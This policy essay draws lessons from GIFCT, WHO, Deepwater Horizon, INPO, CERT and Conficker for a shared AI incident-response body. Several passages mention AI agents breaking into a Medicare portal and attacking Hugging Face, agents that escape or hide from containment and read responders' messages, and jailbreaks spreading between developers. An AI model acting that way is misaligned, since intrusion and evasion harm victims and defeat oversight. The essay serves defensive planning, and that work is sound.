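Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to keep extremist material off their services. Its members share a database of hashes, which are short codes computed from known images and videos. If Facebook finds an execution video, it adds the video's hash to the database, and YouTube can then compare the hash of each new upload with the list. Videos that look alike get similar hashes, so a slightly compressed copy still matches. YouTube decides for itself whether to remove a matching video.

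Hash matching suits official propaganda from groups such as Islamic State, whose followers mostly share the same files. But someone has to find the first copy, and a copy that looks different enough needs a new hash. In early 2019 GIFCT relied on its member companies to find first copies and add new hashes. It did not announce plans to become an independent body with its own staff until that September (Wright 2019, *Platform companies unveil details on extremist content*).

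On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook. The company's account of the response is Rosen (2019), *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views while live. Facebook's automatic detection missed it, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. That report did not get urgent review because, for broadcasts that had just finished, Facebook gave priority only to reports of suicide. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

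In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million during upload and took down about 300,000 after they had appeared, so roughly one in five of the copies it caught had first got past the filter. These counts exclude any copies Facebook never found, and Rosen does not say how many people watched the 300,000.

The filter failed mainly because people kept changing the video. One group re-edited it to defeat detection. Others filmed their televisions or recorded their computer screens, and websites cut it into new formats. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and tried an experimental system that matched the soundtrack instead. It also added these versions to GIFCT's database and shared web addresses with other members, according to Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019). By September the database held over 1,000 hashes from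 the attack, Wright reports.

The sharing function therefore worked, at least eventually. In its review, Facebook blamed the failure on the number of versions, the shortage of examples for training its detection software and its own rules for handling user reports. It had an interest in describing the failure as a hard technical problem, but it also promised to improve how GIFCT's members worked together in a crisis.

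The members then developed the Content Incident Protocol. Under the protocol, GIFCT formally declares an incident, tells its members and the relevant governments, keeps them updated until the volume of content has noticeably fallen, and then holds a debrief (GIFCT, *Content Incident Protocol*). The trigger was fairly narrow. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol Activated in Response to Shooting in Buffalo, New York* (2022) gives three reasons for the activation: the attacker had apparently livestreamed the shooting, the video showed attempted violence against people, and it had appeared on members' services.

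The protocol's first live use came after an attack in Halle, Germany, in October 2019. GIFCT shared hashes of 36 distinct videos, far fewer than over a similar period after Christchurch (GIFCT, 2019). The lower number doesn't prove the protocol worked, because fewer versions may have been circulating anyway. However, VOX-Pol's *What can we learn from the online response*, an outside assessment, found that large and small platforms had dealt with the video promptly and that the protocol had helped the smaller ones. It also found that the video spread widely only on fringe sites.

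GIFCT was still becoming an independent organisation at the time of the Halle attack. Its members had written the procedure before GIFCT had a settled staff to run it, but the procedure still seems to have been useful.

### Ebola

The World Health Organization (WHO) is much larger than GIFCT, and it was lean only in its emergency work. Its International Health Regulations require member states to report certain outbreaks and to build their own ability to detect and handle them. Its director-general can declare an international emergency on the advice of experts. In a health emergency, WHO mainly coordinates governments and aid organisations, although its staff sometimes have to work on the front line.

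In March 2015, during the epidemic, WHO set up an outside review, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which found that WHO had no core funds for emergency response. Less than a quarter of its budget came from members' fixed contributions, and donors had restricted most of the rest to particular purposes. Members had refused for years to raise the fixed contributions, and WHO's money had lost a third of its purchasing power since 2000. After budget cuts between 2011 and 2013, WHO's core team for outbreaks and emergencies had fewer than 10 people for the whole African region.

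The Ebola epidemic began in 2013 and had taken hold in West Africa by the following spring. WHO called the outbreak unprecedented at a press conference in April 2014 but did not then mobilise an international response. Over the next few months, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and some of WHO's own experienced staff warned that the situation was serious. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold (Medical Xpress, *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response*, 2015). By July 2015, an estimated 27,550 people had caught the disease and 11,235 had died, PBS reported.

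The panel attributed the delay to more than money. The staff's warnings either failed to reach WHO's leaders or had no effect on them. The leaders were reluctant to challenge governments, some of which had at first denied the extent of the outbreak, and they worried that a declaration would do economic damage. That worry was reasonable, since more than 40 countries later restricted travel or trade beyond what WHO had recommended, and WHO had no power to punish them. Critics had also attacked WHO for declaring an emergency over the 2009 flu pandemic.

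WHO also had no standard terms for the medical care, evacuation, insurance and hazard pay of the people it deployed, and working these out during the epidemic took a lot of time. Deployments were too short, and some people did not know whom they reported to. Country offices complained that emergency funds arrived slowly or not at all.

A review of the flu pandemic had already recommended in 2011 that WHO create a trained group of staff whom it would automatically release from their normal work in an emergency. Governments did not fully implement its recommendations, and WHO's Africa office was losing emergency staff at about the same time.

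In May 2015, before the outbreak was over, WHO's members agreed to set up a contingency fund with a target of $100 million, which the director-general could spend at her discretion. The panel wanted the money to be available early in an outbreak, before anyone had decided whether it was an international emergency. It also recommended an alert level below a full emergency, which WHO referred to a review committee. In 2016 WHO created a Health Emergencies Programme to run its emergency work.

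The panel considered creating a separate agency but rejected the idea. It estimated that an agency would take one to two years and at least $100 million to set up, and would then cost at least as much again in overheads each year. The agency would also still need WHO's expertise. The same reasoning would favour adding incident response to the Frontier Model Forum or the planned standards authority over founding a third body for AI companies.

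### Deepwater Horizon

Oil companies in the United States funded the Marine Spill Response Corporation after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989. The corporation could collect oil from the sea surface, but the industry had no shared equipment ready to cap a well a mile underwater.

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well, which BP operated, blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig and killed 11 workers. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Stopping the Spill*, a draft paper by the staff of the presidential inquiry, reconstructs the effort to stop the oil. BP had two established options. It could try to close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well, or it could drill a relief well, which it expected to take about 100 days. BP had to adapt or invent everything else:

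| Date | What BP tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April to 5 May | Closing the blowout preventer with remotely operated vehicles | Failed, partly because an unrecorded change meant that one control panel worked the wrong valve |
| 6–7 May | Lowering a 98-ton dome over the larger leak | Icy gas deposits clogged the dome and made it float |
| 16–25 May | A tube inside the broken pipe | Collected about 22,000 barrels in nine days |
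| 26–28 May | Pumping heavy mud, and later rubber and golf balls, into the well | Failed |
| From 3 June | A loose cap connected to a ship | Collected nearly 15,000 barrels a day by 8 June |
| From 16 June | A second ship that burned the oil | Burned up to 10,000 barrels a day |
| 10–15 July | A tight cap with its own valves | Stopped the flow |

BP had discussed a tight cap within a week of the blowout. It dropped the idea in late May, believing that the mud had failed because it escaped through damaged parts of the well's casing into the surrounding rock. If so, shutting the well might force oil out the same way and up through the sea floor, where it would be nearly impossible to contain.

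Several government scientists later offered a simpler explanation, that the oil had been flowing too fast for the mud to push it back. The official estimate when the operation began was 5,000 barrels a day, but the later estimate for early May was about 60,000. BP's head of engineering recalled that the method was unlikely to work above 15,000, so a better measurement in early May might have saved weeks.

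Serious planning for the tight cap began in mid-June, and BP finished installing it on 12 July after rehearsing the whole operation on land. Exxon and Shell then raised new concerns about the well, which took 24 hours to check, and a small leak in the cap took another day to repair. BP closed the cap on 15 July, after the well had flowed for 87 days.

That afternoon the engineers nearly reopened the well. They had agreed beforehand that a pressure below 6,000 pounds per square inch would mean serious damage, and that they would then have to reopen the well within six hours. Above 7,500, it could stay shut for the full 48 hours of the test, and anything in between allowed 24 hours. The first readings were just over 6,600. According to one model, the well might be leaking about 3,500 barrels a day, and the government's science advisers came to think that BP should reopen it at once. Kevin Cook,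 a Coast Guard admiral, reminded the decision-makers that they had agreed on 24 hours for such a reading.

Overnight, a government scientist in California used a colleague's phone photo of the pressure chart to build a better model of the oil reservoir. The model explained the low pressure without a significant leak, and the well stayed shut. The rule also had a safety margin, because a leak of 3,500 barrels a day would take nearly six days to reach the government's limit of 20,000 barrels leaked into the rock.

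The National Commission's staff blamed a lack of preparation by industry and government. The regulator had at most four or five people in Houston to oversee BP. Two of its employees said that if the government took over the operation, they would hire a major oil company to run it. The staff also found that the oil companies and the government had invested too little in response technology, according to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Commission's final report, concludes that the industry will not prepare properly for emergencies without effective government oversight.

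On 21 July, six days after BP closed the well, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips announced the Marine Well Containment Company. This jointly owned non-profit would develop equipment for dealing quickly with a blowout and operate it for the industry. The four companies were competitors, but a blowout at any one of them could shut down drilling for all. The Commission's staff suggested that smaller operators should have to prove they could handle a blowout, perhaps by joining such a consortium.

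### What else was missing

These cases would be good evidence against lean designs only if the missing response capacity caused much of the damage. The table separates it from four other possible causes:

| | Money | Authority | Information | Will to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch | Sufficient | Sufficient on each company's own service | Missing for the first half hour | Present once Facebook knew |
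| Ebola | Short | WHO could declare an emergency but could not make governments cooperate | Poor data, but clear warnings | Short until August |
| Deepwater Horizon | Little for preparation, almost unlimited afterwards | Sufficient on paper, but the regulator lacked experts | Flow rate badly wrong, poor gauges | Short before the blowout |

Funding explains the least about the Christchurch response. Facebook had over 30,000 people working on safety and security, about half of them content reviewers, so it already had its own response team, many times larger than any GIFCT could have funded. A shared duty officer could have sent out hashes sooner and collected new versions of the video from every platform, which would mainly have helped small companies without thousands of reviewers. This would not have removed the copy that was already on a file-sharing site before Facebook knew about the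 attack, and the matching software would still have struggled with screen recordings.

In the Ebola epidemic, a larger team with its own money would probably have saved lives if it had reached the affected countries in April or May. But WHO already had some experienced people and did not act on their warnings, so its leaders might not have acted on the same warnings from twenty more. OpenAI's on-call staff had a related problem in June 2026, when they saw a security alert and let the test continue. A response team helps much more if it can start work without the approval of people who have reasons to wait, so the discretion to spend WHO's contingency fund may matter more than the fund's $100 million size.

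Deepwater Horizon is the strongest case for standing capacity, but mostly for equipment and measurement. BP had plenty of people, but it could not buy a cap that had already passed its tests. In early May, at least 35 people attended a BP meeting, including representatives of competitors and of all four of the world's specialist well-control companies. A contractor recalled that BP bought a machine shop when a team couldn't get to the front of its queue.

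If a ready-made cap had closed the well on day 30, about 3.2 million barrels, roughly two-thirds of the total release, would have stayed in the ground. This estimate uses the government's total of 4.9 million barrels over 87 days, or about 56,000 a day. BP thought that total was too high, but a lower one would not change the proportion much. Day 30 is a guess, however, and the doubts about the casing might have delayed a ready-made cap as well. Better drilling would have prevented the entire release, since the Commission concluded that the blowout itself was preventable.

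### Can a lean body grow in time?

Shared institutions can add functions as they learn, as supporters of a small start expect, but GIFCT, the oil industry and WHO did so only after a disaster. GIFCT's members were using a crisis procedure within seven months of Christchurch. The oil companies announced their joint venture three months after the blowout. WHO had a full-scale warning in the flu pandemic and received the right advice, but its capacity then shrank. If AI companies follow the same pattern, the first serious joint incident will happen before they have a joint response, and the second may too if the first does only moderate harm.

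The cases here favor a lean body that has signed its emergency terms in advance. At Halle, a written procedure seems to have helped GIFCT before it had a settled staff. On the night of 15 July, a written rule kept the Macondo well shut when the advisers in the room wanted to open it. WHO also had written procedures and a binding treaty, but it activated the procedures late and dozens of governments ignored the treaty. The rule may have held at Macondo because Admiral Cook was in the discussion and willing to insist on it. This suggests that AI companies that sign a trigger also need to name someone to invoke it, and that this person should not work for the company that would lose money from a shutdown.

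These three cases are also a biased sample, because people investigate and remember the crises that went badly. An outbreak that WHO's small team contained, or a spill that the surface cooperative cleaned up, would not have produced a famous report. By June 2022, GIFCT and its members had started communications over more than 270 violent events, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022). GIFCT had used its highest level of response for only three attacks since 2019, according to New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*. A message to the right people was apparently enough for the great majority of events.

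The rare serious incidents still need someone available overnight. When GIFCT activated the protocol again in September 2022, for an attack in Memphis, the response ran from 9.06pm until 3.04pm the next day. GIFCT (2022) reports that members added about 50 distinct items to the database during those 18 hours.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The closest parallel with AI is that BP owned the well, the data and most of the expertise, just as OpenAI owned the agents and the logs in July 2026. BP answered the government's questions but did not volunteer information, so officials had to know what to ask for. It held some of its meetings on the failed mud operation in private, until a regulator and an admiral walked into one and said they had a right to be there. Before that operation, BP's chief executive publicly put the chance of success at 60 to 70%, while a contractor who worked on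 it thought privately that the chance was tiny. A shared AI institution that relied on the affected developer for information about an incident would face the same problem.

BP's competitors also behaved much as one might expect AI companies to. They answered BP's call for help, and their warnings on 13 July were serious enough for the government to delay the test. But one industry participant said his colleagues worried about legal liability and may have advised cautiously as a result. He rarely had access to non-public data, and the conference calls had no agenda and sometimes more than 30 people talking over one another. Some officials discounted the competitors' advice because of the competitors' conflict of interest. A shared institution could settle liability, data access and the order of speaking beforehand, without a large staff.

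Outside experts also need a place in the chain of command. Scientists from three national laboratories worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters while the regulator's staff worked on the third, and one member of that staff said he never dealt with the scientists in more than two months. Engineers whom rival AI developers lent to a shared institution could easily end up similarly isolated from others working on the response.

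The Christchurch video also resembles an AI incident in that people were trying to defeat the response. If developer B's testers send C the exact wording of a jailbreak, C can block it, but users will soon find new wordings, much as the 800 versions of the video got around a filter built for one.

### Where it breaks

BP could fail five times and try again with a better device because the oil well stayed in place and did not adapt to the attempts. An AI agent might respond to being contained by moving or hiding. It could also read the responders' plans if it had access to their messages, a risk WHO did not face from Ebola, although the virus spread between countries. An AI response team would therefore need secure communications from the first hour.

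Speed is just as large a difference. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. After three days, BP had only just discovered that its well was leaking, and WHO took months to declare an emergency. Improvised equipment eventually worked in the Gulf, but an AI incident would probably be over before responders could improvise a solution. The case for preparing is therefore stronger for AI than these crises alone would suggest.

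In other respects AI companies have an easier task. A developer can usually switch off its own model, whereas BP's main safety valve failed on the first night. There are only a handful of frontier developers, while WHO has to deal with almost every government, including some that deny they have an outbreak.

It is unclear what the AI equivalent of a well cap would be. The National Commission warned against "fighting the last war", and noted that methods that had worked in the Gulf of Mexico could not simply be moved to the Arctic. GIFCT has since replaced the protocol it built around Christchurch with a new category of incident, as its *Incident Response Activity* explains. A shared AI institution that spent its first budget on tools for tracking an escaped agent might next face a stolen model or a jailbreak that works everywhere. On-call staff, secure communications and agreed access to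 logs would be useful in all three cases, so they are safer to fund first than specialised equipment.

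## Shared bodies in other fields that kept response teams

Computer security has had shared response teams for almost four decades. It got the first one because of the Morris worm, a self-copying program that began spreading across the internet on 2 November 1988. The worm hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal (2015), when the whole network had only about 60,000, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. FIRST, a global association of response teams, reports that responders worked in isolation, duplicated each other's efforts and came up with conflicting fixes.

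Days later, according to Communications of the ACM, two officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent its head a memo proposing a national team that would be on duty around the clock for emergencies. By 14 November DARPA had agreed with the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, later called the CERT Coordination Center. DARPA announced the team on 6 December.

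DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team 34 days after the Morris worm, whereas the Frontier Model Forum took about 20 months to get its information-sharing agreement signed. DARPA could move quickly because it did not need a group of rivals to agree, and because the new team would coordinate and advise but could not switch off anyone's computer. An AI body with equally modest powers could probably start about as fast if a government paid for it.

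One team was not enough. The US Department of Energy soon formed its own, and other organisations followed, each with its own funding, reporting rules and users. In October 1989 the WANK worm, which struck NASA, exposed how badly the teams communicated with each other, a problem made worse by different languages, time zones and technical conventions. The teams formed FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, in 1990 to fix this. They stayed in place, and FIRST served mainly to connect them. AI companies are roughly where computer security was in 1989, as some have their own on-call teams but no known procedure links them.

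BCS, the British professional body for computing, says that FIRST's members must meet certain standards, accept inspection and publish their contact details. BCS counted 442 members in 90 countries. The rule on contact details alone would have been useful in Australia, where OpenAI's notice of the Medicare break-in went to a public inbox and was left unopened.

Joining a forum does not ensure that a team communicates with the other members, though. In 2003, IT World Canada's *Finishing FIRST* concluded that the forum had probably achieved its "somewhat limited goals", but that many teams were still not communicating and malicious code was still disabling networks. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes the early responders as a tight-knit community that could not easily trust newcomers. Six AI companies whose safety staff know each other can avoid that problem for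 a while, but an incident that reaches a payroll company or a foreign start-up would require them to work with strangers from the first day.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

The US nuclear industry went much further than the computer responders did. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion piece by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj. In December 1979, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

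Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over a hundred interviews, is the best-known account of why they did it. As the title suggests, an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin the owner of the best-run one, so every company had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their reactors and to let them look at its own. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", in which the industry polices itself as a community, and argues that it can be remarkably effective.

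The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, also tied the companies together financially. It in effect made the plants each other's insurers, as the pro-nuclear blogger Devanney points out, so they would all have to pay for a serious accident at any one of them.

INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant about every two years. Some are INPO staff and others work at rival companies' plants. They watch people at work, including operators handling emergencies on a simulator, and compare what they see with standards that often exceed the legal requirements. The plant receives a written list of strengths and weaknesses and a score from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The company's chief executive hears the score privately. The company then commits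 to specific changes, and later visitors check whether the corrections worked.

This work takes many people. INPO had a staff of about 360 in 2007, including people on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) gives almost the same number today. In 2006, companies also lent INPO more than 600 other people for short assignments. Lending would suit AI companies as well. An engineer could spend two years on a response desk without giving up a career to wait for emergencies, and would return knowing how other developers work.

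INPO's budget was $81.6 million in 2007, and most of it came from dues. Divided equally among its 27 members, that would be about $3 million each. Six AI developers splitting the same budget would pay less than $14 million each. But Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, which suggests that matching INPO's headcount with 360 such engineers would cost $360 million a year, more than four times INPO's budget.

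### Reports that somebody follows up

The second tool is the exchange of operating experience. US plants send INPO more than 2,000 reports a year about faults and other events, typically within 50 days. INPO's analysts look for problems that could occur at other plants and send out warnings. For instance, after one plant found damage inside an emergency diesel generator, others could inspect their own generators before they failed. Blandford and May argue that the nuclear industry has to study minor incidents and near-accidents as well as disasters, because small events may foreshadow larger ones.

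This resembles how the Frontier Model Forum handles jailbreaks, except that INPO follows up. Plants must act on the recommendations in INPO's most serious category of warning, and the next evaluation team reviews what they did. Under the Forum's scheme, one developer may never learn whether another patched its model.

Fifty days is reasonable for prevention but too slow for an emergency. For unusual situations, INPO's computer network has a separate channel that lets the affected plant inform every user at once instead of answering the same questions repeatedly. A similar channel would help Developer A, which has an agent loose and three companies calling.

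### Why members put up with it

INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive speaks to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the membership. It had never done so as of 2007, but the threat is serious because the operators' mutual insurer reads INPO's evaluation reports. INPO says suspension would limit a company's ability to get insurance. Devanney thinks insurance would be nearly impossible to get for a plant outside INPO.

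The accreditation of training programmes is an example of this pressure. A separate board makes the decisions, and the utilities hold at most two of its five seats. In 2006 the board put 12 programmes at two plants on probation for six months, and both plants had to invest in considerable changes before it renewed the programmes' accreditation.

INPO is also backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. Their *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) provides for exchanging experience and data and records that the NRC has the statutory responsibility. INPO keeps its evaluations from the public so that people will speak frankly to its teams. But it encourages plants to let the NRC read the results on site, and it must make sure that any defect it discovers is reported if the law requires it. A shared AI institution could copy these terms almost word for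 word. They would address part of Hoefer's worry about candid reports, but not the part about lawsuits. INPO's members agree to avoid involving its documents in litigation, but their agreement does not bind an injured outsider.

Such a close relationship between the inspectors and the regulator has its own risks. INPO writes the industry's part of the US government's safety reports to other countries, including the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. In 2025 President Trump nominated an executive then on loan to INPO for a seat on the NRC, according to Nuclear NewsWire's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. Neither fact shows that anyone was lenient with a plant, but critics who already call the planned AI standards authority a cartel would object to similar arrangements there.

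### Help before and after an accident

In 2006, INPO made 289 assistance visits, with 327 experts from the industry, to help plants with maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection and similar matters. These visits were not emergency response. INPO also watches for plants whose performance is declining between evaluations, and a persistently weak plant gets a special oversight board.

Electricity companies have an arrangement for emergencies that is closer to what AI developers would need. Under the Edison Electric Institute's *Mutual Assistance Agreement*, a company accepts one set of terms that applies whenever it requests and receives staff or equipment from another, for example after a storm. The agreement covers electricity supply in general, not reactor accidents in particular. It is a working example of the lean design with terms signed in advance, whereas WHO had to work out insurance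 and hazard pay during the Ebola epidemic.

Nuclear operators added shared equipment after March 2011, when a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. The US industry stocked two centres, in the Memphis and Phoenix areas, with pumps, generators and other emergency equipment, and set a target of delivering it to any US nuclear plant within 24 hours. Plants keep their own portable equipment to use until the shared equipment arrives. BP had no such shared stock in 2010 when it needed a cap for its well.

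The two layers make sense for AI too, although 24 hours would be far too slow. Each developer would need automatic controls for the first minutes, and the shared desk would take over problems that last longer or spread to another company. The delivery target is weak evidence that the nuclear arrangement works, because drills can test the trucks and the connections but not delivery over roads after an earthquake or to several plants in trouble at once.

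### How much credit INPO deserves

US nuclear plants became safer and more reliable after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of their former level.

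These are INPO's own figures, and INPO was not the only cause. The NRC became much stricter after Three Mile Island, and a plant earns more money when it keeps running, so owners had other reasons to fix things. Every US operator joined INPO from the start, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare. Rees's favourable verdict carries more weight because he came from outside the industry. Even so, the figures are about preventing accidents, which makes them good evidence for standing staff who inspect and follow up, but very little evidence of how a standing team performs once something has gone badly wrong.

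### What the inspectors missed

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

INPO later called this a defining moment for the industry and blamed a poor safety culture at the plant. Every US plant carried out INPO's recommendations, and in 2003 INPO began special reviews of leaks and acid corrosion in reactors of that type. But INPO wrote in its 2007 report that it had given no plant a 5, the score for a substantially reduced safety margin, in over a decade. That period includes 2002, so the plant did not receive a 5 even with a hole in its reactor's lid. INPO may not have scored the plant again until after the repairs.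 Even so, the score did not flag the danger before then.

The Fukushima accident exposed a different gap, in the reviews run by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Nuclear companies founded WANO after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster to send teams of peers to plants around the world, and Fukushima's owner was a member. The reviews concentrated on how well people ran their plants and largely left out whether a plant's design could survive a tsunami or what the staff would do after losing all power. After the accident, WANO extended its reviews to emergency preparedness and some aspects of design.

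American plants had similar weaknesses. When INPO inspected them after Fukushima, it found that some did not fully comply with the rules on explosions and fires introduced after the September 2001 attacks, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Plants To Step Up Emergency Plans*. It also found problems with where plants stored their emergency equipment, and it wanted plants with several reactors to prepare better for an emergency at all of them at once. INPO had been visiting American plants for three decades by then. Inspectors mostly find what they look for, so a body that scores AI developers on their sandboxes could easily miss that nobody answers the emergency phone at night.

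### Conficker and the volunteers

Supporters of a lean body can point to Conficker, a large cyber emergency that people handled without any institution. In November 2008 this worm began infecting Windows computers whose owners had not installed a recent security update. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network that one person can command. Each day every machine generated the same list of 250 web addresses and contacted them for instructions. The worm's author could take control by registering any one of those addresses, so the defenders had to block all 250.

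The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) describes how Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that run domains such as .com tried to contain the Conficker worm. They discussed how to do this in January 2009. On 28 January, about ten weeks after the worm appeared, the Shadowserver Foundation, a security group in these discussions, set up a mailing list. A week later many of the participants met at a conference in Atlanta. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, waived its fees so that they could register addresses in bulk. By 12 February they held every address on the worm's list for the next ten days.

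The author responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, across more than 100 countries' domains. The group had less than three weeks to bring in the organisations that ran those domains. Nearly all of them cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked the whole list. But in March it had missed two or three addresses through human error, and nearly a million computers had switched to the new version. That version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, which made blocking addresses less useful.

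Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the effort had stopped the malware's author from launching a major attack. This is hard to check, because nobody knows whether the author was planning one. Cleaning up the infected computers went badly. At least five million were still infected when the study appeared, and nobody had identified the author.

NANOG's *The Conficker Working Group Lessons Learned Document* stresses that the Rendon Group did the study independently, although the US Department of Homeland Security paid for it. Most of its evidence, however, comes from 15 members of the working group, who also reviewed the draft. They consistently wanted a few paid people, never more than five, to manage the volunteers and check the daily lists. None recommended a standing organisation to handle all threats, since each threat is different. They preferred small groups that form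 as needed and use existing communication tools, vetted contacts and data rules.

This is the strongest support for the lean design from any of these cases, since it comes from people who had done the work. However, the new group drew on a community of responders that had been fighting such attacks since the late 1980s. Many of the volunteers already knew each other, and one interviewee guessed that 80 to 90% of the names would also turn up in other efforts of this kind. The volunteers' employers paid their salaries.

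The Conficker response also depended on people working nights and weekends. ICANN (2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year, and several members told the Rendon Group about burnout. By late March 2009 the mailing list had at least 300 people, and some members worried that the worm's author was on it. The interviewers asked a few members whether the community could have handled two threats of this size at once. One thought it would have found a way, and another said there was "no chance". A third believed it had already failed to do so, because Zeus, another piece of criminal software, had spread while members were busy with Conficker.

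Conficker also left responders an unusually long time to act. The volunteers could take ten weeks to organise because the worm stayed on infected computers waiting for instructions. By contrast, the attack by the agents that broke into Hugging Face took three days.

### How the bodies compare

| | CERT Coordination Center | FIRST | INPO | Conficker Working Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Standing team at a research institute | Its members' own response teams, with a small secretariat | About 360 in 2007, some on loan | Volunteers, mostly on their employers' payrolls |
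| Funding | US government | Each team's own organisation pays for the team | Mainly members' dues | Employers' time, donated servers and waived fees |
| Authority over others | None, it coordinated and advised | Entry standards and inspection | Scores, pressure on company boards, suspension | None over its members, though some could block addresses on their own domains |
| Confidentiality | Depended on personal trust | Depended on trust between teams, with public contact details | Private reports, open to the insurer and in practice to the regulator | Vetted mailing lists and a neutral data store at a university |
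| Regulator behind it | None | None | The NRC | None, and government agencies gave little information back |

CERT, FIRST and the Conficker volunteers managed without a regulator because they asked fairly little of their members. INPO sends outsiders into a company's plant to evaluate it, and is backed by an insurer, a regulator and its members' near-total dependence on one another. A shared AI institution that keeps a contact list and lends out engineers would be closer to the first three. One that could demand a developer's customer records, or tell the developer to suspend an account, would need backing more like INPO's.

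### Which conditions AI developers meet

Frontier developers have plenty of money and expertise, so neither is the obstacle to a shared response team, and there are few enough developers to meet in one room. The Frontier Model Forum has also solved much of the antitrust and confidentiality problem for sharing information. The Conficker volunteers had feared that competition law might apply to companies defending the internet together.

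Frontier AI developers are only partly hostages to each other's mistakes. After OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia announced rules for every frontier developer operating there, so OpenAI's mistake will affect its rivals too. Bhardwaj argues in Live Science that the largest AI companies increasingly see themselves as each other's hostages. But an AI company can also gain from a competitor's disaster by taking its customers. American electric utilities had little opportunity to do that in 1979 because they mostly served separate territories.

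Competitors can cooperate. INPO survived the deregulation that later made some of its members compete, and rival antivirus companies worked together on Conficker despite quarrels over publicity. In both cases, though, members would rarely have lost a customer because of what they shared, whereas an AI developer might lose customers by suspending a service.

Membership is a bigger gap. Every company that operates a US nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and Nuclear NewsWire reports that TerraPower has become the first developer of a new type of reactor to join. The planned AI standards authority would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models at first. It would also be harder to know who should belong, because model weights are easier to hide than nuclear facilities, as Bhardwaj notes.

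AI developers have no known equivalent of the nuclear insurer either. An insurer could give the shared institution real influence without a new law by refusing to cover companies outside it, or by charging them much more. This would probably work best on smaller developers, since the largest might choose to bear their own losses. Price-Anderson went further by making all the nuclear plants share the cost of a serious accident, but this required legislation.

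The missing regulator is probably the hardest gap to fill. The White House accord is voluntary, the September plan for a standards authority has no government supervisor, and Australia's new regulator has not been set up yet. Bhardwaj thinks private coordination works only inside a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. INPO's record supports him where a body has to inspect and discipline its own members. He is too pessimistic about emergency help, because the Conficker volunteers achieved a good deal with almost no government support.

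AI developers could therefore start now with a round-the-clock desk, engineers on loan and a mutual assistance contract, without waiting for an insurer or a regulator. Stronger powers may have to come later, as some of INPO's did. INPO began giving chief executives an overall assessment of their plants only in 1983, four years after Three Mile Island.

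## Tests and pilots of joint monitoring

A duty desk shared by rival AI developers can compare only what they send it, and experts think they should send more. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other specialists ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among ways to improve AI security. They ranked it only sixth for cost-effectiveness, behind incident response playbooks, which came third. A ranking can't show whether pooled data would catch anyone, and developers have so far tried only parts of joint monitoring.

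### What developers could pool

| What goes into the pool | Who holds it | Form to share it in | What the institution does with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of malicious accounts, such as email addresses, payment cards and internet addresses | Each developer's abuse team | Scrambled identifiers | Tells both developers, who each review their own account |
| Traces that agents leave at third parties, such as server names and stolen passwords | The victim, hosting companies and often the agent's developer | Lists of traces, to compare with each developer's own server names and decoys | Puts the victim in touch with the developer and warns other members |
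| Counts of incidents and near misses | Each developer | Monthly totals by type | Asks for details when one type rises at several developers |
| Status of training runs during an agreed pause | The developer and whoever runs its data centres | Signed statements, plus totals of computing use | Sends an assessor when the two disagree |

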